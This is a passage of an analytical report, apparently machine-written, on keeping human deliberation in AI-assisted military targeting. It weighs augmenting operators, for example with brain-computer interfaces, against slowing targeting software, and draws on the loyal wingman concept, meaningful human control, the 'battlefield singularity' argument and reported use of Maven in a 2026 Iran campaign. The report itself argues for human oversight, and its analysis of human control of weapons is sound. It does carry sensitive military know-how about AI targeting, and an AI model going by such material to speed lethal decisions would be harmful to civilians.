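# Faster Human Operators or Slower Machines: How to Preserve Deliberation in Combat

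## What is the choice, and what counts as deliberation?

Several air forces are developing "loyal wingmen", armed drones that would fly beside a crewed fighter jet under its pilot's supervision. Frank Kendall, as US Air Force Secretary, envisaged up to five for each jet. The pilot would send the drones off in some direction to look for certain kinds of object, without steering them. Their onboard artificial intelligence (AI) would search and give her a list of targets to choose from. Christian Enemark's *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers what happens if the list comes faster than she can check it. The software may have tagged a civilian aircraft as an enemy, and she may miss the error in the rush.

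Enemark distinguishes three responses. Her air force could remove her from the decision and let the AI control the weapons. It could build limits into the AI, for example on how fast it processes data, so that targets come at a rate she can follow. Or it could help her follow targets at a higher rate, which Enemark considers doing with a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns brain signals into commands and, in some designs, sends information back to the brain. He sees problems with all three. Giving up human control can be too risky militarily and unacceptable ethically, a slowed AI may lose to an enemy that acts faster, and he ultimately advises against the BCI.

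Leaving the weapons to the AI ends human deliberation about the attack, so the rest of this report compares a faster operator with a slower machine. Both come in more forms than Enemark's examples. An operator is anyone who approves, supervises or can stop a use of force, whether in a cockpit, at a console or in a targeting cell. Augmentation is anything meant to raise that person's speed or capacity, including drugs, brain stimulation, displays that adapt to workload, and training. Designers can slow the machine by capping the rate at which targets reach people. They can also add pause points, where the process stops until a set time has passed or someone has made a specified check.

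Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five drones nominates one target a minute and a proper check takes forty seconds. The pilot then receives a nomination every twelve seconds and can check only three in every ten. For her to check them all, augmentation would have to shorten each check to twelve seconds, or a limit on the software would have to reduce nominations to three every two minutes. Either change would let her keep up, but the two are equivalent in practice only if a twelve-second check is still the same check, which depends on what checking consists of.

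### The decision cycle and the loop

The standard military model of the pilot's task comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who wanted to explain air combat in the Korean War. Boyd described a continuous cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, usually called the OODA loop. The pilot observes a radar return, then orients by working out what it probably is and what it means for her mission. She decides whether to attack and acts, and the result gives her something new to observe. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), US doctrine has taken from Boyd the view that success often depends on completing the cycle faster and more accurately than the opponent.

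Software can support different phases of the cycle. According to Drinkall, the US Army's TITAN ground station gathers and displays battlefield data, which helps with observing and orienting. Thunderforge, a US planning system built on large language models, proposes courses of action, which helps with deciding. Orienting is easy to underrate because a good display can make it look finished. Human-factors researchers study it as situation awareness. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) gives the usual three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A pilot who reads a "hostile" tag on an aircraft has reached only the first level. She comprehends the tag when she can relate the aircraft's height and heading to nearby air routes, and she projects when she can tell where the aircraft will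 be by the time a missile arrives.

The word "loop" also has a separate sense, which describes a person's role in relation to an automated system. A system with a human in the loop attacks only on a person's command. A system with a human on the loop can attack by itself while a person watches and can override it. A system with the human off the loop, or out of it, selects and attacks targets with no human input.

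In *The End of the Loop*, the army lawyer Jason DiNapoli (2026) argues that the US Defense Department should stop judging AI by these positions. One of his complaints is that a person's position depends on how one draws the loop. In one version of the drone case, the pilot only gives the opening order. If the loop includes that order, she is in it. If the loop starts when a drone picks out a target, she is on it at best, and the former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen would count her as out of it.

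DiNapoli also objects that the terms set no standard for the quality of what the person does, so an inattentive operator is as much in the loop as an alert one. His example is the US Army's C-RAM, a gun system that detects, tracks and shoots down incoming rockets, artillery and mortar rounds. An operator counts as in the loop because they certify the target, but they usually have little time to do it. A former operator described the job as pressing a button that authorises the weapon, and said it comes close to the limit of human reaction. The loop terms are still a handy shorthand for who can start or stop an attack, but they don't show whether anyone thought about it.

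A further distinction is between weapons and the software that informs people's decisions. Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon system is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, with no more input from an operator. A decision-support system fuses intelligence, nominates targets or proposes actions, and a person accepts or rejects its output. As Puscas points out, software that identifies a target and presents it to a human for a decision is not autonomous as such.

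The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is thin in practice. DiNapoli describes three programs that the US military tried out together in 2020. TITAN compiled the data, Prometheus recognised threats and generated coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets to weapons. Together they cover much of the path from sensor to shot, but the directive doesn't govern them because none is a weapon. A loyal wingman drone supports its pilot's decision if it gives her a list, but it is an autonomous weapon if she has told it to fire at will, a possibility that a Raytheon vice president raised in 2022. Decision support matters more for the choice between faster operators and slower machines, because it leaves a person with something to decide.

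### Meaningful human control and the clock

Most attempts to say what that person must contribute use the term "meaningful human control". The idea is that people must have enough information, time and power over a use of force to be answerable for it, but states have never agreed on a definition. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2021), first written for a United Nations expert meeting in 2016, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a human who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, is not substantively in control.

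From there they arrive at four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability. The third element requires a person to start the process while the information behind it is still relevant, and something to be able to intervene before harm follows. "Timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, depending on the technology and the harm it might do. Where the weapon works faster than people can, the intervention may also come from another system or process. An automatic cut-out that trips within a microsecond would therefore count as timely intervention, even if no person had considered the decision.

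Of the four definitions DiNapoli compares, only the one from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that campaigns on autonomous weapons, mentions sufficient time for deliberation. DiNapoli himself thinks even the ability to intervene is too strict a condition, since states already field defensive systems that do not meet it. He would call control meaningful if a human can understand and shape the system's outcomes.

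Enemark holds that control must be meaningful "in a temporal sense". His examples involve both the time the pilot needs to override the AI before a missile strikes and the time she needs to check whether the AI has tagged the target correctly or estimated the damage well, which are easy to confuse. She can press an abort switch in a moment, but finding out that the supposed enemy is an airliner can take much longer, and until she finds out, she has no reason to press the switch.

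### Deliberation and ratification

In this report, deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against an attack, with relevant information and a real possibility of deciding either way. Ratification means approving a machine's recommendation without an independent check that could have changed the outcome.

An observer in the cockpit could not tell deliberation from automatic approval, since in both cases the pilot looks at a screen and approves. Approval rates don't help much either. If the software is right 99 times in 100, an operator who deliberates well will approve about 99 of its recommendations, while one who approves everything will approve all 100, including the one with the wrong target. The definition also requires independence, which a pilot does not get by checking a doubtful tag against the confidence score that the same software gave it. Even a careful check cannot change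 anything if she has no time or authority to act on it.

Deliberation and ratification describe how someone reached a decision, and neither guarantees its quality. An operator may ratify a strike that hits a lawful target, or make a terrible mistake after deliberating. Some decisions involve neither, such as when a pilot fires on impulse with no machine advising her.

The legal duty to verify a target gives some idea of what information is relevant. Sari (2026) divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target in legal terms, and individuation, which means settling which person or object the attack is aimed at. A pilot could carry out some of these and ratify the rest, for instance by confirming which aircraft the drone is tracking but accepting the software's classification of that aircraft as hostile.

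She does not have to do everything herself, and Roff and Moyes expect different people to act at different points in the process. But Sari argues that the duty concerns the specific person or object the system ends up engaging, so nobody can fully discharge it when switching on an autonomous weapon. If he is right, careful thought at headquarters before the mission does not make up for a lack of it when a drone selects a target.

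Noel Sharkey wrote *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) as chair of ICRAC. It offers the most useful scale for classifying a given arrangement, adapted from research on how people supervise machines.

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person can be shown to deliberate |
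| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

Levels 1, 2 and 3 all put a person in the loop, but Sharkey's verdicts on them range from ideal to unacceptable. His reasons come from the psychology of fast, automatic thinking, which jumps to an unambiguous answer, readily believes what it hears and ignores missing evidence. Someone thinking this way could mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter, when a look around might show that he is shooting at a wolf to protect his goats. Slower, deliberative reasoning can catch such errors, but it needs attention and memory, and is easily disrupted by stress or pressure to answer quickly.

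Level 4 is the clearest case, because the operator has little time and the attack goes ahead unless somebody acts. The description of level 3 does not limit the operator's time, but Sharkey rejects it because a single recommendation invites automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. He supports this with one experiment on an interface for supervising missiles in flight, which is thin evidence for ruling out every system in which a person approves a machine's choice. Still, more time would not automatically answer his objection. The pilot with five drones is at level 2, where Sharkey worries particularly about ranked lists, since people may take the top entry unless they have the time and attention to do otherwise.

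Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use a version of Sharkey's scale that they describe as only slightly modified. At their first level the human "selects" targets, whereas Sharkey's human deliberates about them. At their fourth the human can override the program, but they don't mention a restricted time for doing so. These changes may do no harm for their purpose, which is to determine what kind of shared control the law should require for each use of a weapon. But they remove the scale's references to deliberation and limited time, which are the concerns of this report, and so put a supervisor with two seconds to abort on the same level as one with ten minutes.

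Drinkall applies the idea to decision support as "meaningful human deliberation", which he treats as a precondition of meaningful human control. He defines it as the operator's capacity to critically assess and compare the courses of action an AI proposes, under uncertainty, with enough time and enough awareness of the system's limits for "reflective judgment rather than passive acceptance". Awareness of the system's limits is a useful addition, because an operator who does not know how the software tends to fail has little idea where to look for errors. Drinkall expects language models to weaken this capacity through automation bias, persuasive prose and shorter decision cycles. He bases this on other people's research. His own experiments, 90 simulated crises, measured which targets the models chose and involved no human operators.

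### Can a quick choice be a deliberate one?

Sharkey and Drinkall both rely on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's contrast between fast, automatic thinking and slow, analytical thinking. Research on how experts decide gives a reason to doubt that this contrast is enough to settle the choice in favor of slower machines.

For the US Army study *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Gary Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described a difficult, non-routine incident, and the interviewers then looked for points at which the officer could have acted differently. The officers showed signs of comparing two or more options side by side at fewer than 12% of the 156 points examined. At over 80%, they recognised a familiar type of situation and the action typical for it. According to an account on the USDA Forest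 Service website, about 80% of the decisions took less than a minute, and the firefighters said they had never made any decisions and had simply followed procedures.

Klein calls this the recognition-primed decision model, and Kahneman and Klein describe its steps in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. One plausible option comes to the commander from experience, and he imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work in the situation. If it would, he acts on it. If it has a flaw, he modifies it, and if he cannot easily modify it, he moves on to the next most plausible option and repeats the test.

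The original evidence consists of people's memories of their own thinking, and Klein and colleagues admit that they largely inferred where the decision points were. In their favour, the interviewers looked for deliberate comparison first and turned to other explanations only when they could not find it. Later studies found the same pattern in other fields, including military command and control.

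These findings fit poorly with Drinkall's definition, which requires an operator to compare courses of action, something skilled commanders rarely do. They fit better with defining deliberation as weighing reasons for and against an action. A commander who pictures his crew on a roof, realizes it will not hold and changes the plan has found a reason against the plan and acted on it, even if this took twenty seconds. More time might not have improved his choice. Klein and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training in analytical methods improved people's decisions when they had enough time, but there was no evidence that it helped when time was short.

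So a quick choice can be both good and deliberate, but people develop the necessary skill only under certain conditions. Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting the failures of intuition, expected to disagree with Klein but mostly did not. They conclude that the likely quality of an intuitive judgment depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that learning requires immediate and accurate feedback, which experience can give only if the task is predictable.

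An expert's confidence does not indicate whether a judgment is accurate. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt certain he could tell how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he felt no less certain.

War partly meets these conditions. As in poker, much is uncertain, but some moves reliably improve the odds, and a pilot can learn many of them in training. Judging a machine's list of targets is a different skill. To learn it, she would need to have seen many wrong tags and found out soon afterwards that they were wrong, and after a real strike she may find out late or never. Klein's commander also reads the smoke and the building himself and forms his plan from what he sees, whereas the pilot receives a conclusion from software that has done the recognising for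 her. She can still test that conclusion in her mind, as he tests his plan, provided the display shows her the evidence behind the tag and she knows what a false tag looks like.

Speed alone, then, does not distinguish deliberation from ratification. The commander who drops a bad plan within twenty seconds has deliberated, while a staff officer who spends an hour on a machine's target file has only ratified it if the officer signs without consulting anything else. Time limits how much a person can check, and the pace of C-RAM leaves time for almost no checking. But ten more seconds would help the pilot with five drones very little if she can look only at the tag the software has already given her.

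## Is combat becoming too fast for human decisions?

More time to check a target is useful only if the fighting allows it. Some military writers expect that AI will soon make combat too fast for human thought, forcing commanders to leave most decisions to machines. If they are right, a force that slows its machines will lose, and one that speeds up its operators will only delay the point at which combat outpaces them.

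### From the "singularity" to hyperwar

Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) surveyed Chinese-language writing on military AI. Some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, anticipated a battlefield "singularity", when the human mind can no longer keep up with the speed of operations. Commanders would then move from in the loop to on the loop, and machines would do most of the fighting. Chen Hanghui of the PLA's Army Command College, quoted in Scharre's *Hyperwar*, wrote more bluntly that the human brain "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines".

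Kania does not present this as Chinese doctrine. The PLA appeared to have no formal AI strategy in 2017, and she thought its technical and command officers probably held different views. She also traces much of the interest to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which influential PLA strategists took as proof that AI could play an integral part in command. The match is weak evidence about tempo, because Go players take turns, see the whole board and make moves that take effect immediately.

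In the same year, the retired US Marine general John Allen and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, published an article called "On Hyperwar". The American Security Project quotes their definition of hyperwar as a type of conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that responses become nearly instantaneous. In another text, Husain and Allen describe people giving broad inputs while machines plan, execute and adapt, making thousands of individual decisions.

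Chen's version and the definition of hyperwar disagree about cause and effect. In Chen's version, combat speeds up until people can no longer take part, so a force has no choice about removing them. In the definition of hyperwar, combat is fast because people are already absent, so a force that gains speed this way has chosen to remove them.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has done much to develop the idea in English. His version depends on scale as well as speed. Armies group soldiers into squads, platoons and companies because a commander can usually direct only three to five units at once. Software has no such limit, so it might coordinate thousands of drones in a swarm, and an enemy might need a swarm to fight it. People could then change the general instructions but not intervene in the fighting. In his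 book, Scharre thought this unlikely in the near or even the medium term. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he still said it might take several decades.

The shared argument has four steps:

1. Machines shorten each step of the decision cycle.
2. The side that completes the cycle faster wins.
3. People are the slowest step.
4. Militaries will therefore remove people from the cycle.

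### Does faster processing make a faster force?

Machines shorten the steps that involve handling information. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, AI can compress observing and orienting "to near-zero". That is plausible for reading a radar track, but much less so for watching a house for three days to learn who lives there, since most of that time is spent waiting for people to come and go. Acting has physical limits too, because crews have to load weapons and aircraft have to reach the target.

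How much a force gains from processing information faster depends on how much of the total time that processing took. Suppose an air strike takes six hours from first sighting to impact, and processing information accounts for one of them. Software that cuts this hour to a minute shortens the strike by about a sixth. The same software could make a much bigger difference to the defence of a ship, where the total time is very short and processing takes up much of it.

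Real cases support the claim that the faster side wins. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre cites the US advance on Baghdad in 2003, when American forces moved rapidly and precision bombing disrupted Iraqi command. An army in the Iraqi position keeps responding to what happened six hours ago. But Scharre adds that the faster side must also gather more information, make better decisions and carry them out in a coordinated way. Human commanders did all this in 2003, and part of their advantage came from slowing the enemy down. A force already hours ahead would not necessarily gain much by saving another minute.

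Speed also doesn't necessarily make up for bad decisions. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines decided faster but badly. Work's question is about the competitive pressure to speed up, which can be strong even if nobody knows whether the faster side would win.

### How long do people have?

Whether people are the slowest step depends on the kind of fighting. For planned strikes, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites press reporting that US commanders in the war against Iran received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. Precise times for other kinds of combat are harder to find. Three rows of the table below are worked examples with assumed speeds and distances, so they give only a rough order of magnitude.

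| Situation | Time | What sets the limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in defence against rockets and shells | Close to the limit of human reaction | The incoming round | A former C-RAM operator, cited by DiNapoli |
| Missile defence of a ship | About a minute | The incoming missile | Worked example: 300 metres a second, detected 20 km away |
| Air combat at long range | Under a minute | The enemy's missile | Worked example: 1,000 metres a second, fired from 40 km |
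| Artillery fire on a moving vehicle | A few minutes at most | The target's movement | Worked example: at 30 km/h, it is 500 metres away after one minute |
| Nuclear warning | Minutes | The incoming missiles and the policy for responding | Scharre, interviewed by 80,000 Hours |
| Cyber defence | About a day from disclosure of a flaw to the first observed attack | The attackers | The Cipher Brief, on an industry tracker |
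| Planned strikes | Hours or days, reportedly cut to minutes | The attacking force | Kahn and colleagues |

The singularity argument fits missile defence best, and its conclusion has already come true there. Scharre notes that countries have had air and missile defences with an automated mode since at least the 1980s. Once a crew switches it on, the system detects and shoots down incoming threats by itself. People still decide whether to switch it on and may have hours to think about it, but on Sari's view of the law, that decision does not replace checking each target.

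Militaries have had automated missile defence for forty years without automating everything else. This is evidence against a general shift towards machine control, but it is limited because, as Scharre adds, forces have seldom used the automated modes in conflict and the software for other tasks is much newer.

Cyber defence has changed faster. The Zero Day Clock tracker measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. This average fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. The Cipher Brief article also reports the tracker's projections that it will fall to an hour before the end of 2026 and to a minute by 2028. An engineer can review a proposed repair in a day but not in a minute. The figures describe the first attack anywhere, so most defenders have longer, and the projections may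 be wrong. Still, the average fell from a year to a day in about five years, so "several decades" seems a poor guide to cyber operations, though it may be a better one for war on land.

In nuclear warning, a faster machine can give people more time to decide. Leaders must decide between the first alarm and the last moment when a response is possible, and the warning system and launch procedure use up part of that time. Suppose the interval is ten minutes, confirming the alarm takes four and carrying out an order takes two. The leader has four minutes to decide. If software confirms the alarm in one minute, she has seven. Scharre considers this a legitimate case for AI in nuclear warning, provided that it also makes the information more reliable. The benefit depends on her keeping the extra three minutes, which she would lose if a rule set an earlier deadline.

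### Speed the enemy imposes and speed a force chooses

The enemy sets some of these time limits, and the force itself sets others. One way to tell which is to ask what would happen if the operator took another five minutes. The enemy has set the limit if a missile would hit the ship, but the force has set it if the only result would be a longer queue of targets.

The enemy only partly sets the deadline for striking a moving artillery target. The enemy's driver decides how long the vehicle stays within reach, but the attacker can let it go. The consequences of doing so may be trivial, or severe if the vehicle is a missile launcher about to fire. Nuclear deadlines are also partly a matter of policy. Scharre points out that the United States and Russia have both built arsenals that should be able to survive a first strike and retaliate. The incentive to launch on warning comes from the fear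 that waiting would leave a country badly weakened.

An operator who has fifteen seconds to decide on each target may feel the same pressure whether the enemy or her own headquarters sets that pace. But headquarters can change its own orders, so a pace it has chosen is easier to slow than one set by the enemy. The singularity argument tends to obscure this option because it presents tempo as something imposed on armies.

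### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

The best recent evidence on the speed militaries choose concerns the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command platform that Palantir runs for the US military. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says it now takes in more than 179 data feeds. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) summarises her as saying that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 a day with them.

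These are press figures for what the system can do, and it is unclear whether "process" means detecting an object, nominating it or preparing a strike on it. Taken at face value, 1,000 targets a day is roughly one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 is one every 17 seconds. If twenty people review them in two twelve-hour shifts, with one person to a target and no breaks, each reviewer has about fourteen minutes per target at the lower rate and just under three at the higher one. Keeping the fourteen minutes at the higher rate would take a hundred reviewers, so hiring more people is another way to preserve time, provided they are competent and have the authority to reject targets. Manson also describes an army artillery targeter, initially sceptical, who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one person's experience, but the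 short review times make it plausible.

Before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty personnel and, according to Kahn and colleagues, performed comparably to the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which needed over two thousand support staff. They cite a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco, so this is a researcher's comparison rather than an official statistic or a news report. They also write that the corps cut targeting time by a factor of 100. Because the staff ratio is also about a hundred to one, a saving in labour may have been misreported as a saving in time. Even if the staff comparison is sound, it shows only that fewer people can produce as much, not how carefully they examined each target.

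After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, advertised the campaign's speed. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of the command, called this opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq. Central Command claimed more than 5,000 targets in the first ten days, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. On the war's 32nd day, Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) gave the Trump administration's total as 11,000.

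These counts are official, but officials have confirmed only part of the explanation for them. Cooper acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" without naming any. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says her own reporting identified the tools as Maven and Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. She adds that AI was not necessarily the reason for the first day's thousand targets. A force that chooses when to start a war can prepare its target list in advance, and in that case the first day's total measures how fast it could drop bombs. We can learn little from that total about how long anyone considered each target, including the school in Minab where a strike killed more than a hundred children that day.

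The official counts also imply that the pace fell. After hitting 1,000 targets on the first day, the force hit about 440 a day until the tenth day and about 270 a day over the following three weeks. (A later *Newsweek* article puts the total at 13,000 after one month, which is hard to reconcile with the administration's total at the time.) Even the first day only matched what Maven could reportedly process before it had language models, and the later rates were far lower. Analysts may discard many of the targets a system processes, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But there is no sign in them that the campaign was short of machine-generated targets, so something else seems to have limited it after the first day.

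Claims about how much time AI saved are less reliable than the strike counts. WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says* quotes Cooper saying that AI can turn processes that took hours or days "into seconds", but Kahn and colleagues, relying on Manson, say minutes. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) reports a drop from as much as 72 hours to a few hours in the time between finding a target and striking it. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports a drop from 12 hours to under a minute in the time needed to deliver targeting information. Several of these figures may be true at once, because a database search and a complete strike are different processes. For the same reason, none of them can be taken as the time needed to decide on a target.

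Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made the largest claim. In an interview that Democracy Now! replayed, he said that planning strikes on about a thousand targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had now done equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, the labour per target fell more than a thousandfold. Sankar was describing his own company's product, but if he is even roughly right, cutting the labour also removed the chance for dozens of people to notice a mistake.

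A defender of the fast opening could argue that Iran's missiles left little choice, since every launcher destroyed in the first hours could not fire back. Cooper spoke of making decisions "faster than the enemy can react". This is a serious reason for haste on the first day, and against mobile launchers on any day, but a weaker one for rushing a decision about a fixed building in the fourth week. Manson distinguishes the Iran campaign from a future war in which both sides use AI faster than people can think. She describes the campaign as an unprecedented use of Maven by one side, so it is evidence of chosen speed much more than of a singularity.

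### The parts of war that stayed slow

Critics of the singularity argument often reply that other parts of war have always been slower than processing information. Troops and fuel have to move, clouds hide targets, and governments have to decide what they want. According to the foreword to an Air University volume on human–machine war, armies must also still be able to seize and hold land, because people live there. AI may improve planning for all of this, but it cannot move a convoy as fast as it processes information.

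The later course of the Iran war supports the reply. *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) reported a preliminary peace deal by mid-June, more than three months after the first strikes. The deal did not hold. In July the United States bombed Iranian positions around the Strait of Hormuz for two weeks and then stopped. *CENTCOM chief advised halt of Iran strikes due to 'exhausted' targets* (Güngör, 2026) relayed an Axios report that Cooper told the White House the listed targets were "mostly exhausted" and that more strikes would serve no strategic purpose without a major escalation. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that air-defence interceptors were running low. Central Command declined to comment, and this account rests on unnamed sources.

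If the report is accurate, the campaign ran short of worthwhile targets and interceptors, which faster target review would not have supplied. Politics also slowed the campaign. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) mentions that diplomacy led by Oman also influenced the halt. By September, four people familiar with the discussions were telling Reuters that President Trump's aides wanted to keep the war from escalating before the November elections (Bose, Pamuk and Slattery, *Trump aides seek 'quiet' in Iran war but say attacks may intensify*, 2026). These decisions took weeks or months, and saving minutes on each target did not shorten them.

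Speed had not brought victory by late November either. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Iran was still striking American military targets in the region and oil tankers in a strait that was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the targeting systems maximise the number of potential targets without addressing whether striking more of them achieves anything.

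This is a good objection to measuring success in targets per day, but it doesn't show that fast targeting failed. The early strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and Cooper reportedly judged that the July campaign had significantly degraded Iran's ability to attack ships. Fast targeting may have achieved much of what commanders wanted even though the war's political aims were not met. Nobody can know how a slower campaign would have gone. But the Iran war does show that a very fast opening is not enough to win, which weakens the case for cutting the time spent checking targets when the enemy isn't forcing the pace.

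### Will militaries remove people?

Even where people are the slowest step, removing them is only one possible response. The war in Ukraine is a useful test because both sides have had strong reasons to automate. Kasapoğlu (2025), in *Hyperwar, artificial intelligence, and Homo sapiens*, generally expects hyperwar to arrive, but observes that drone warfare has so far produced a new class of highly lethal human operators instead of autonomous killer robots. Scharre likewise says that people remotely control most of the drones there, and that the drones do not really cooperate. Technical limits may have held automation back as much as any preference for human control, so this could change quickly.

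The Chinese writers do not agree on removing humans from decisions either. Kania's later article, *Minds at War*, describes a continuing debate within the PLA. Some scholars warn against autonomous decision-making. Others would eventually automate tactical decisions but insist on human control of strategic ones, with AI in a supporting role. In her 2017 report, Kania noted that the PLA tends to concentrate authority at the top. Leaders who distrust their subordinates might therefore prefer to rely on machines, or they might be just as unwilling to delegate to a machine as to a junior officer.

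Many of the same strategists argue instead that if combat is getting too fast and complex for the human brain, the PLA should enhance the brain. Kania reports Chinese military interest in brain-computer interfaces, magnetic stimulation of the brain and the wakefulness drug modafinil as ways to help people keep pace.

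## How much faster can an operator be made?

Thinking is only part of what slows an operator down, although the Chinese strategists who want to enhance the brain assume it is the whole problem. To approve an attack, a pilot has to perceive the target, understand what it is, weigh the reasons for and against attacking it, and act on her decision. Most forms of augmentation shorten only one of these steps.

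The pilot with five drones needed forty seconds for each check and had to get down to twelve. Suppose she spends four seconds finding the object on her display, twenty working out what it is, fifteen weighing the attack and one entering her answer. A device that read the answer straight from her brain would save at most that last second. Even if finding the object and entering the answer took no time, the other two steps would still take thirty-five seconds, and she would have to do them in about a third of that. In close-in defence, the operator does little besides perceiving and pressing, so taking a tenth of a second off the movement may matter.

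### Faster, or only less careful?

Saving time helps only if the operator doesn't make more mistakes as a result. Psychologists often analyse this trade-off between speed and accuracy with the drift-diffusion model, which treats making a quick choice as adding up evidence. Suppose an operator has to say whether a blurred shape is a tank or a truck. Each moment of looking gives her a little evidence, some of it misleading. She answers when the running total reaches the limit for either "tank" or "truck".

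The drift, v, is the average rate at which the evidence points to the correct answer. The bounds, at +a and −a, represent how much evidence she requires before answering. The noise, s, is how much the evidence varies from moment to moment. If she starts halfway between the bounds, then:

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)

Her total response time also includes a fixed period for sensing the picture and moving her hand. In the table, s is always 1, and the fixed period is assumed to be 0.4 seconds except where the movement gets quicker.

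| Change | v | a | Fixed time | Decision time | Total time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 0.40 s | 0.76 s | 1.16 s | 12% |
| Quicker movement | 1 | 1 | 0.27 s | 0.76 s | 1.03 s | 12% |
| Lower bar | 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 s | 0.23 s | 0.63 s | 27% |
| Better evidence | 1.2 | 1 | 0.40 s | 0.69 s | 1.09 s | 8% |
| Better evidence, used for speed | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.40 s | 0.53 s | 0.93 s | 12% |

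Lowering the bar saves the most time by far but more than doubles the errors. An experimenter who recorded only response times would miss those errors and call it the best form of augmentation. Better evidence, which might come from a sharper image or greater skill, makes the operator slightly faster and also more accurate. She can use the improvement purely for speed by lowering her bar until the errors return to 12%. Even then the gains are limited, because halving her decision time without adding errors would take evidence about 41% better.

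The model works well for perceptual choices that take a second or two. It does not fit a judgment of proportionality, the legal test of whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A commander making that judgment has no steady stream of evidence pointing to one correct answer. He may also stop to ask for more information, or realise that he has misunderstood what the attack is for.

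### Cutting out the hand

The best-measured attempt to shorten the last step comes from driving. In 2011 Stefan Haufe and colleagues had 18 people in a simulator follow another car at 100 km/h, 20 metres behind it. Every 20 to 40 seconds the car in front braked hard, and the drivers had to brake too. The researchers recorded brain activity through 64 scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG) and muscle activity in the right leg. They trained software to distinguish an emergency from normal driving.

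*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a 2016 review by Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, including Haufe, puts the time saved by a simple real-time version at about 130 milliseconds, which shortens the braking distance by 3.66 metres at that driving speed. The team repeated the study with 20 drivers in a real car on a closed track, and the signals again revealed the intention to brake before pedal movement did.

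The result is solid but modest. Some of the gain may come from the leg muscles, which start to contract before the foot reaches the brake. *Emergency Braking Evoked Brain Activities during Distracted Driving* also notes that the comparison was with a system that relied on the pedal response alone. A camera filming the driver's foot might therefore recover part of the time without any electrodes. Nguyen and Chung (2019), in *Detection of Driver Braking Intention Using EEG Signals During Simulated Driving*, claim a much larger lead of about 600 milliseconds, with 91% accuracy, but they tested only ten people. Emergencies are also rare, so a system that misread even a few per cent of ordinary moments would often brake unnecessarily.

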